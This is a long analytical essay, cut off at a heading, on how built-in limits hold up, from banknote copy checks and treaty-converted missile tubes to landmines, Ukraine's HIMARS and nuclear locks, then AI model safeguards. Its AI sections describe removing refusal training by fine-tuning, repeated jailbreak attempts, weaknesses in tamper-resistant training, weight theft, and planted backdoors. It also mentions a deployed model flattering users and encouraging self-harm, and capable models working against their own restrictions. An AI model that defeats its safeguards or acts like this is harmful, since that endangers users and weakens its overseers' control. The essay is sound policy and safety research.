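Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, who had broken the Dallas chip, found that one copier reacted to a pattern of five small circles on euro notes, which also appeared on several other currencies. A group of central banks developed a separate detector, which it supplies to makers of printers, scanners and image-editing software. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003 without announcing it, and customers found out when the program would not open a scanned banknote. Some complained that they had lawful reasons to work with such images.

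Checks against copying banknotes have lasted more than twenty years, although they are weak security and free image editors without the detector have always been available. They have survived mainly because most people have no use for a copied banknote. No company can therefore make money by selling a way round the checks, as NiceHash could with Nvidia's limiter.

Even with a copier that will reproduce banknotes, a forger has to imitate the paper, the watermark and other features, and he faces up to 20 years in an American prison whatever equipment he uses. The US Secret Service has said that digital printers produced less than 1 per cent of the counterfeit money it recovered in the country in 1995, but about 60 per cent by 2013. The forgers who used them evidently found equipment or software that worked. The checks in copiers may have stopped many others who tried on impulse, but nobody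 can count them.

### Reward, numbers and legal risk

| Device | Reward for removing the limit | Identical units | Legal risk | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere tractors | Avoiding a dealer's bill and delay, sometimes at harvest | Many of each model | Low for an owner making repairs, higher for a seller of tools | Some locks broken by March 2017 |
| Nvidia cards | At least $2.50 a day per card in March 2021 | Millions | Low in practice | Under three weeks for the first version; three months (partly) and a year (fully) for the second |
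| Machine tools | Use of a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars | Few of each model | High for a smuggler, low for a plant that its own state protects | Unclear |
| Copiers and scanners | None for most people | Many millions | Long prison terms for counterfeiting | More than 20 years against casual users |

Legal risk seems to have affected how widely a method of breaking a lock spread more than whether someone found one. NiceHash released its unlock under its own name, and any miner could download it. Cracked tractor firmware also existed, but farmers had to be invited to a forum and pay for it. A skilled farmer working on his own tractor faced little legal risk, but most farmers needed help from others, who were subject to the ban on supplying tools.

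Machine tools differ from graphics cards in number, price and how long a lock must last. A weapons plant may need to unlock only five machines. If the engineering cost $1 million, that would be $200,000 a machine, less than many new five-axis machines cost. A relocation lock also has to last for the machine's whole working life, whereas Nvidia's limiter mattered only while cryptocurrency mining was profitable.

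## Have states relied on limits built into weapons that other states hold?

Governments have used built-in limits to reassure other states that a weapon cannot do something they fear. Those states then have to judge whether they can examine the limit, how quickly the holder could remove it and who would gain if it failed. By contrast, a government that approves the export of a machine tool only has to satisfy itself that the relocation lock works.

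### Submarine tubes and bombers under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

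Either side could take a launcher or bomber out of the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it could no longer launch ballistic missiles or carry nuclear arms. The United States converted part of its force and kept the equipment in service. It limited these weapons to satisfy Russia, but unlike DJI or Nvidia, it held the weapons itself and had the drawings and tools to undo the conversions.

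The US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, and nine submarines appeared to be finished by March 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*. As far as outside analysts know, crews removed the gas generator that ejects the missile and bolted the tube's cover shut. Converting B-52H bombers to a non-nuclear role largely meant removing the connection between a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism and the aircraft. The Air Force finished with 66 nuclear-capable bombers, 46 of them B-52Hs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

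In February 2018, when both sides had to meet the New START limits, Russia complained that it could not confirm that 56 missile tubes and 41 B-52H bombers were incapable of nuclear use. The 41 presumably included aircraft in storage. Russia also objected to four "training silos", which the United States did not count because they were replicas that could not launch anything. The American total was already close to the limit of 800, so counting all 101 tubes, bombers and silos would have put it well over.

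Nobody seriously disputed that a crew could put a gas generator back and unbolt a cover. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could inspect the tubes as long as the treaty lasted.

The treaty's text partly supported each side. Its protocol let the converting side choose among several ways of converting a tube. One was to make the tube too short or too narrow for the smallest missile that side deployed, which would have been hard to undo, but another was to remove launch equipment. But the converting side had to convert the tube in a way that let the other side confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, it had to give a demonstration, though the treaty did not say that the demonstration had to convince the other side. By one account, the negotiators had kept the procedures simple partly because Russia had complained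 about the cost of eliminating weapons under an earlier treaty.

Reopening the 56 converted tubes would let the United States deploy about 250 more warheads, if the Navy had the missiles to fill them, which helps explain Russia's interest in the tubes. This estimate assumes about 4.4 warheads per missile, based on a submarine that returned from patrol in June 2017, probably with 88 warheads on 20 missiles. But the United States had an easier way to expand. Its 399 deployed land-based missiles carried one warhead each, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the force could carry up to 800, about 400 more than were deployed.

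In 2018 a Russian foreign ministry official said that the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only after the United States returned to full compliance. Russia nevertheless agreed in early 2021 to extend it for five years.

### When the inspections stopped

The American reply depended on inspections, which both sides suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused American visits from 2022 and declared the treaty suspended on 28 February 2023, giving up its own way of checking the American tubes. It also refused to convene the joint commission, where the two sides could have settled the argument over conversion.

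According to the State Department's report, U.S. inspectors had been able to check Russian warhead counts up to ten times a year. Russia declared how many warheads sat on each missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. U.S. satellites could not supply the same information. Without the inspections, the department still had high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits in 2024, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

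Before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. Later that month an American official said he knew of no informal understanding to observe them, according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*. The dispute over conversion was still unresolved.

Events soon supported Russia's claim that the work was reversible. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reports that, after the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to make its whole B-52H fleet nuclear-capable again if ordered. That would affect 30 of its 76 aircraft. A July 2025 budget law had also set aside $62 million to convert submarine tubes to take additional missiles, but barred the Navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, a few weeks after the treaty was due to end.

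There is no public evidence that the United States reversed a conversion while the treaty was in force. It kept the limit because it chose to keep the treaty. For Russia, the main value of a closed tube was warning time, since reopening tubes takes work that inspectors might notice. That warning became much weaker when inspections stopped.

### Mines that stop working by themselves

Landmines go on killing people after a war because most have nothing that disarms them when it ends. In 1996 governments agreed to build a time limit into some of them, under the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a convention on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

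The protocol distinguishes between two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows the mine up automatically. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because a part it needs, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. The strictest rules require both:

| Type of mine | Built-in limit required |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, delivered by aircraft or from a distance by artillery | No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days; no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days |
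| Anti-personnel, laid by other means outside a guarded area | The same |
| Anti-personnel, laid by other means inside a marked, fenced and monitored area | None, but the army must clear the area before it leaves, or hand it to another state's forces that accept the duty |
| Anti-vehicle, delivered by aircraft or from a distance | Self-destruction or neutralisation with a back-up, "to the extent feasible"; no failure rate |

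If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines that just meet the standard, up to 1,000 may still be intact after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. If the two mechanisms failed independently, the back-up could fail in only one case out of a hundred to meet the standard. But the failures may be linked, which can help, because a battery that dies early may stop the mine from destroying itself but also from working at all. People clearing the field still have to treat all 1,000 as live, since they can't tell from the outside which ten are dangerous.

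Some mines also have an anti-handling device, a tamper response that targets people clearing the field by setting off the mine when they try to move or disarm it. The protocol bans any self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has stopped working.

States could delay applying the self-destruction and self-deactivation rules to older stocks for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. Belarus invoked this clause in March 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank. The status list in the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* showed 106 parties in July 2025.

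The protocol provides for no inspections. Governments meet every year and report on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, but they do not have to publish test results or failure rates. Another state could test mines it had captured or bought. It would need about 30 mines in a row to self-destruct to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent do. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days, it would need about 3,000 in a row that no longer work, which is more than it could obtain.

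Wartime use could provide a larger sample. An army has to record how many mines it scattered and when they should self-destruct, and must share those records once the fighting stops and neither side's troops remain on the other's territory. A clearance team could then estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of intact mines it finds by the number recorded. The estimate would be too low if the records overstated the number of mines or the team missed some, and it would not show how many of the intact mines still worked. The 10 per cent and 1 in 1,000 figures are therefore design targets and do not establish how mines perform after years in a depot or a hard landing on rocky ground.

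An army that scatters mines has little reason to tamper with their self-destruct timers, because its own troops may have to cross the same ground. A manufacturer, however, may be tempted to save money on the timers. Civilians have the most to lose if the timers fail, but they have no part in checking compliance. Many governments chose not to rely on timers at all and joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left, so the weaker rules of the 1996 protocol now matter more for them.

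### Launchers that would not fire the longer missile

In spring 2022 the United States agreed to send Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, with guided rockets that reach about 70 to 80 km. The same launcher can fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 km, which the Biden administration refused to supply for fear of escalation. In September Russia's foreign ministry said that sending longer-range missiles would cross a "red line".

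In December 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers before delivery so that they could not fire ATACMS missiles. The United States had by then sent or promised 38 of the launchers, according to Trevithick (2022), in *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

The alteration was a precaution against Ukraine getting the missiles from a third country. Eight other states had ATACMS, among them Poland, Romania and Turkey. Any of them would have needed American approval to pass the missiles on, so the built-in limit mattered only if one of them did so without it. Officials also told the newspaper that they worried Ukraine might break its promise not to strike Russian territory with American weapons.

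The Pentagon would not discuss the configuration of the launchers, and the method has never become public. Trevithick suggested that the launchers might run a reduced version of the software. A physical block would have been more complicated, because the missile's pod is designed to have the same dimensions as a rocket pod.

The limit built into Ukraine's launchers gave Russia little assurance. The United States did not announce it, and Russia could not inspect a launcher without capturing one. Russia could observe only that no ATACMS were landing, which would also have been true if Ukraine had unaltered launchers but no missiles. The alteration may still have reassured the officials who ordered it.

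The limit is also untested. Ukraine had no ATACMS to load, so it had no reason to try to defeat the limit, and there is no public sign that it tried. It did quickly make up for another omission. From April 2022 the United States sent M777 howitzers without satellite navigation or onboard computers. Ukraine could supply these parts itself, as Nvidia's customers could supply the missing software, and it installed its own systems. In May, media reports credited howitzers using them with helping to stop a Russian river crossing, according to the German broadcaster DW.

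The United States reversed its policy the following year. On 17 October 2023, after Ukraine used ATACMS against airfields at Berdyansk and Luhansk, the White House confirmed that it had provided the missiles (Ostiller, *White House, Ukrainian military confirm provision of ATACMS to Ukraine*, 2023). *Ukraine attacks with ATACMS missiles. Day 603 of war* (2023), from the Polish think tank OSW, indicated that HIMARS had fired them. If HIMARS did fire them, someone, most likely the United States, had removed the limit within 11 months of the first report of it. An analyst had told DW earlier that year that Washington could reverse the alteration whenever it chose. But The Kyiv Independent pointed out that the M270 launcher can also fire the missile, and Ukraine had received M270s from Britain, Germany and France. No public account explains when or how anyone changed the HIMARS.

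Since then, the United States has restricted the missiles by withholding permission. The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles* (2025) reports that from late spring 2025 a Pentagon review let the defence secretary veto strikes inside Russia, and in effect blocked them for months. The story came from *The Wall Street Journal*, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon quietly blocks Ukraine’s use of US missiles against Russia, report says*. The veto reportedly also covered the Storm Shadow, a European missile, because it depended on American targeting data, according to the podcast Arms Control Wonk's *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes*.

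American officers had a similar power from the first year of the war, when they supplied coordinates for HIMARS strikes and vetted virtually every one, according to *Key Takeaways From America's Secret Military Partnership With Ukraine* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. A supplier that provides the targets can allow one strike and refuse the next, whereas altered software blocks every use of the missile. The supplier loses this control once the holder can find targets for itself.

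US officials may soon approve the kind of third-country transfer they wanted to prevent in 2022. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a possible transfer of ATACMS from Turkey to Ukraine, along with 12 M270 launchers, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *صفقة تسليح جديدة لكييف.. واشنطن تدرس نقل صواريخ أتاكمس لأوكرانيا*.

### Sharing nuclear locks

The United States has also considered helping other nuclear powers lock their own weapons against theft or disobedient officers. American officials reasoned that locking only one side's weapons was not enough, because an unauthorised launch by anyone could start a war. The United States would therefore also suffer if another country's lock failed. But a country that accepted a foreign lock had to consider whether the supplier had kept a way to operate it.

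In the early 1970s, American officials helped France with its work on weapon locks. They were not free to hand over weapon design information, so they used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The French designed and built everything that went into their weapons, so they could check all of it. Bad advice might have wasted their time, but it could not have put a hidden component in a warhead.

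China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it believed that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. Later PALs are tied to the weapon's firing system, so describing the lock in detail means partly describing the warhead.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one of its weapons. Some experts in the government wanted to share PAL technology with Pakistan. Harold Agnew, who had seen the lone sentry on the runway in 1960, also thought that preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whichever country had the weapons. The administration concluded that the law prevented sharing the technology, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. The Pakistanis also objected, because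 they feared that an American lock would contain a kill switch.

The United States instead spent about $100 million, according to a 2007 account, on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistan's guards. A hidden fault in a helicopter would cause problems but could not disarm Pakistan. Pakistan reportedly developed its own coded locks, and American officials said they believed its arsenal was secure.

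Pakistan would have found it hard to settle its fear of a hidden switch by inspecting the locks. A page on PALs at Columbia University quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". The features that keep a thief out would also obstruct a buyer's engineers. The buyer could ask for the drawings and open a random sample of locks to see whether they matched. Opening one might be enough if every lock contained the same switch and the engineers recognised it. But if the supplier had altered only 5 locks out of 100, a buyer who opened 10 would have a 58 per cent chance of missing all the altered ones.

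The supplier would have to agree to this, and if Pakistan could take a lock apart and understand it, it would learn much of what the United States had refused to tell China. A simpler lock of a kind not used on American weapons would have been safer to share, but Pakistani engineers could probably have designed one without help.

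## How do restrictions trained into AI models hold up once someone else has the model?

Developers train an AI model to refuse to help make a weapon by adjusting its weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned. The refusal therefore has no separate part that anyone could remove or inspect, whereas a buyer who fears a hidden switch in a nuclear lock can ask to take one apart. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and keep adjusting them.

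### How developers train a refusal

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the weights determine those probabilities. Training usually has three stages:

1. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Predicting chemistry texts well requires a good deal of chemistry, so the model picks that up too.
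2. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers. For a dangerous request, the good answer is a refusal.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training by the last two methods as the industry's main protection against misuse.

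Suppose a model refuses a dangerous chemistry question 5 per cent of the time after pretraining and 99.9 per cent of the time after the other two stages. Those stages have made a refusal more likely, but the chemistry is still in the weights, and no code separates an authorised user from anyone else. The developer also cannot list every request the model will refuse, because the model generalises from its training examples and sometimes refuses harmless requests or answers dangerous ones.

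Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They found that it usually adds a minimal change on top of them, which they compared to a wrapper, and that further fine-tuning can undo this change. In lock terms, trying different wordings until the model answers resembles picking, and altering the weights is a bypass.

### Filters around the model

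A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also add filters. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. The developer can change a filter in an afternoon without retraining the model, and can also record requests, check who its customers are and close accounts.

Filters are separate from a model's weights, so even if a developer publishes them alongside an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the user decides whether to run them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release but trivial for the user to disable.

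How well a restriction holds therefore depends on who has the model. The five questions that separate one built-in limit from another have different answers for a customer who uses the model over the internet, for someone with a copy of the weights, and for the developer:

| Question | Customer | Holder of the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the limit sit? | In the weights, and in filters on the developer's computers | Only in the weights | Wherever the developer puts it |
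| Who holds the secret, and is it shared? | There is no code, but a wording that works for one customer may work for all | There is no code, and every copy is identical | The developer can keep versions without the limit |
| Does the model need the supplier to work? | Yes, for every request | No | The developer is the supplier |
| What does tampering do? | It may cost the customer the account | Usually nothing, and a spoiled copy is free to replace | Nothing |
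| Is there an unrestricted substitute? | Open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable | Altered copies that other people have published | It does not need one |

### The customer

A customer, like the owner of a Starlink terminal, never has the thing that enforces the limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that developers can make model-level safeguards "fairly robust". They recommend combining refusal training and filters with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to deal with weapons. They report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded.

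The figure is impressive, but a public service has many customers. If one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, a customer who makes ten attempts has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Someone who makes ten attempts from each of a thousand accounts has a chance of about 39 per cent. Attempts are also not independent, because a person who finds a wording that works can share it, and it then works for everyone until the developer fixes the flaw.

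A cap on attempts therefore matters as much here as it does for a short PAL code. The developer can enforce a cap only if it can tell when many accounts belong to one person, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to verify customers' identities. A customer who repeatedly tries to bypass the safeguards would lose access and have to pass the identity check again.

The developer can also correct a mistake for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version.

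Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that training and filters limit what a model says "but leave its capability intact", and that capable models repeatedly get past them. They also consider a threat that makers of drones and tractors don't face, which is that the model itself may work against its restrictions. A model running as an agent with wide access to a computer works in the same software as the rules meant to restrict it. Ma and colleagues propose backing up training and filters with a mechanism in the chip that can slow a model down while it runs.

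The experiments below strongly support the claim that the capability remains intact. That claim does not refute Hendrycks and colleagues' view on its own, because a customer gains little from a capability they cannot reach. The two sides disagree mainly about how reliable a restriction must be to count as holding. A restriction that fails one time in several thousand protects well against a fraudster who needs help every day, but poorly if a single answer could help someone start an epidemic.

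Fine-tuning services can weaken a model's restrictions even when the developer keeps the weights. Many developers let customers adjust a hosted model, which gives customers some influence over the weights without a copy of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. A developer can still screen the training data that customers send, monitor how they use the altered model and withdraw it, but it can do none of this for weights on someone else's computer. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting the release of weights leaves the basic vulnerability in place.

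### Training meant to survive alteration

According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples. Several teams have tried to build models whose safeguards would survive such retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known attempts.

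They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and trained it to process text on a dangerous subject as if it were random noise. They then ran 750 rounds of a drill. In each round, simulated attackers fine-tuned the model for 64 steps to recover the lost knowledge, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. The team then changed the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. In symbols, training looked for weights θ that minimise

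λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L₁ is small when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L₂ is small when the original model keeps its useful abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts, and for biology the team weighted resistance to attack four times as heavily as usefulness.

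The choice of L₁ was crucial. When the team tried to maximize the simulated attacker's errors, the attacker did badly for a few steps and then recovered. It failed throughout its run when the team instead made the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next token.

To measure the result, the team used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions do not ask for weapon designs. They test neighbouring expert knowledge as a stand-in, and a guesser gets 25 per cent right. The team then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, by default for 500 steps each, and averaged the scores:

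| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no safeguard | Earlier method (LLMU), after attack | New method, before attack | New method, after attack | General knowledge, without and with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

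The earlier method lost most of its effect, while the new one kept the model's score close to what guessing would get. But on the general questions, where guessing would also get 25 per cent, the safeguarded biology model lost about 30 per cent of its score above that level. A company choosing between two free models would probably choose the one without the safeguard.

The same method did much less to preserve refusals. After being attacked, the ordinary model complied with 72.5 per cent of harmful test requests and the specially trained one with 63.9 per cent. The specially trained model's score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

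Averages are also a poor guide to a security feature. If 25 attacks left a model at 30 per cent and one restored it to 70 per cent, the average would be about 31.5 per cent, but an attacker needs only the one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better than others against their method.

### How the tests went wrong

Qi and colleagues tested how well this safeguard held up, along with another, RepNoise, which also pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model protected by it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples.

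The team used only the kinds of attack that each safeguard's developers had said it could resist. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, program and data, but put the attacker's training data in random order, which the original test had not done. With only that change, the defence failed in some of the five runs. Both safeguards also failed after other small changes, such as slightly rewording the test prompts.

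Qi and colleagues compare an honest claim about a safeguard to the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Claims about open-weight safeguards had been broader than the tests behind them. They also found that a model's score on WMDP sometimes had little to do with whether it had lost the hazardous knowledge the benchmark tests.

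The version of the first safeguard that Qi and colleagues tested was claimed to resist as many as 5,000 steps. A revised version of the paper, which cites their criticism, claims resistance to hundreds. Similarly, the NSA failed to pick Sandia's switch in two weeks, and then a Sandia engineer picked it. In both cases, one team's failure to defeat a limit showed little about what the next team could do.

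### Leaving the knowledge out

A model gets its knowledge from pretraining, so a developer could remove dangerous material from the training text before the model learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter worked in two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much computation. A program first searched each document for terms that the team had taken from papers on dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed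 every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total.

The team also had to fix the test, because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right. They dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered one on dangerous biology, and close to guessing on the harder version of the test. They did about as well on everything else. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

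Circuit breakers, like other trained safeguards, restrict an ability the model still has. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled them, although nobody was trying to. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same fine-tuning, because they had never learned any that it could bring back.

### Where filtering stops working

Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model to read it. Casper and colleagues note that experts find more than beginners when they search, and that nobody seems to have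 tested whether large models with knowledge of a subject also find more than models without it.

The team also trained the filtered models on false biology written by another AI model. This did not help and often raised their scores on the real questions. The team suspects that the models still learned enough from the false texts about how biology sounds to make better guesses.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. In experiments, models trained on data with rude or harmful text removed were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could keep a model ignorant of a class of pathogens but could not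 reliably make it refuse to help attack a particular country, because planning an attack draws on ordinary geography and logistics.

Subjects with both good and bad uses are difficult for a similar reason. A programmer who finds flaws to fix them needs to know what an intruder knows, and it is an open question whether a filter can remove the bad use and keep the good one.

The models were also much weaker than those that companies release, and the team tested them only with multiple-choice questions on biology facts. But according to Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data proved ineffective for gpt-oss, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish what they removed, so outsiders cannot tell why one filter worked and another did not.

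### Open-weight models in 2026

Casper and colleagues published their review of the field in August 2026, though most of the work it covers dates from 2025 or earlier. Developers of safeguards often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other people, the best result the reviewers know of is resistance to several hundred training steps. The 10,000 steps reported for filtered data is a better result, but it comes from the team that built the filter. Casper and Kyle O'Brien led that team and are also the first two names on the review, so its favourable view of filtering isn't independent.

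A limit of 10,000 steps is also low in absolute terms. The team's attacks took about 17 hours on two chips and used about one token for every 1,800 used in the original training. According to the review, thousands of steps might cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main expense would be good training material. The data and questions for WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material might take more expertise.

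Only one person has to pay that cost. In the formula for the cost of a freed drone, F/N + v, v was the cost of the work on each device. For a model, v is close to zero because copying a file costs almost nothing. If someone spent $50,000 to restore a missing ability and 10,000 people downloaded the altered model, the cost would be $5 per download. Removing the limit from DJI drones worked similarly, except that each owner still had to install the firmware.

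Copying also weakens any tamper response. When a stolen nuclear weapon disables itself or a bank's security module erases its keys, the thief loses the use of that device. If an AI model became useless when someone altered it, the thief could start again from another copy of the file.

According to the review, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sites that host models have trouble finding the ones that break their rules.

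Developers also cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. DJI could change how its drones behaved by sending an update, at least for owners who installed it. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but this does not change existing copies.

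The law mostly does not address the removal of safeguards. Gomes writes that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The training that removes safeguards needs too little computation to count as significant.

Gomes still opposes a general restriction on releasing weights. He argues that countries without large data centres depend on open-weight models, and that if they lose access, their users will turn to unofficial copies and unsupervised providers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrower restriction, under which states would agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Their proposal implies that trained safeguards would not be enough, and they say elsewhere that anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards.

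### Releasing part of a model

Developers can choose something between a hosted service and a full release, such as letting a small group use a model and watching for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to remove the model's safeguards, much as Sandia's engineers attacked their own locks. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test.

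A developer can also split the model, running some layers on the user's computer and the rest on its own servers. Because the user has only part of the model, the developer can cut off service, as SpaceX can with a Starlink terminal. Splitting slows the model because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. An attacker can also study this traffic and try to reconstruct the missing layers. This is easy for small models, and nobody yet knows how much harder it gets as the hidden part grows.

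Other methods help to trace a model after release. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which published model an altered one came from, and developers can plant a hidden signature in the weights. Much like Remote ID for drones, these methods may help someone identify a model already in use, but they don't stop anyone from using it.

### When the developer chooses the limit

A developer can give different customers different limits on the same model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI set looser cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for selected customers than for the public. SpaceX had similarly exempted Ukraine's Starshield terminals from the speed cap on ordinary ones.

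The argument for giving verified users more access is that refusals affect a hospital's security team and the gang attacking it alike, since both ask the same questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want verified researchers, such as virologists who study pathogens, to get abilities that anonymous accounts do not. The limit depends on the identity check, which an impostor can get past, as Russian soldiers did by paying Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals.

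Filtering the training data would allow a safer version of the same arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. The database would stay on the developer's computers, so a person who stole the weights would not get the dangerous knowledge. With a model that has two sets of safeguards, a thief gets the full ability whichever set is in use.

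Theft of a model's weights matters most when the thief is a state. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can protect weights from terrorist groups and disloyal staff, but they think it implausible that developers could keep them from a superpower. Trying to do so could take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A state that steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, identity checks and account records, and it has the engineers to retrain the model and remove its restrictions.

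The same paper suggests that a company could deter theft by announcing that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, so that anyone who stole and used them might be open to attack. The announcement could be true or a bluff, and a thief would struggle to find out which. Honest customers would struggle too, and a foreign government that had licensed the model would have reason to worry about backdoors, as Pakistan did about American locks.

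## Can hardware hold an AI restriction in place and prove it to another state?

Anyone can copy a model's weights, but each copy needs chips to run on, and few companies can make those. Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Several groups of researchers therefore want to build restrictions on AI into the chips, where retraining the model can't remove them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would affect few other users.

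### How a chip proves what it is running

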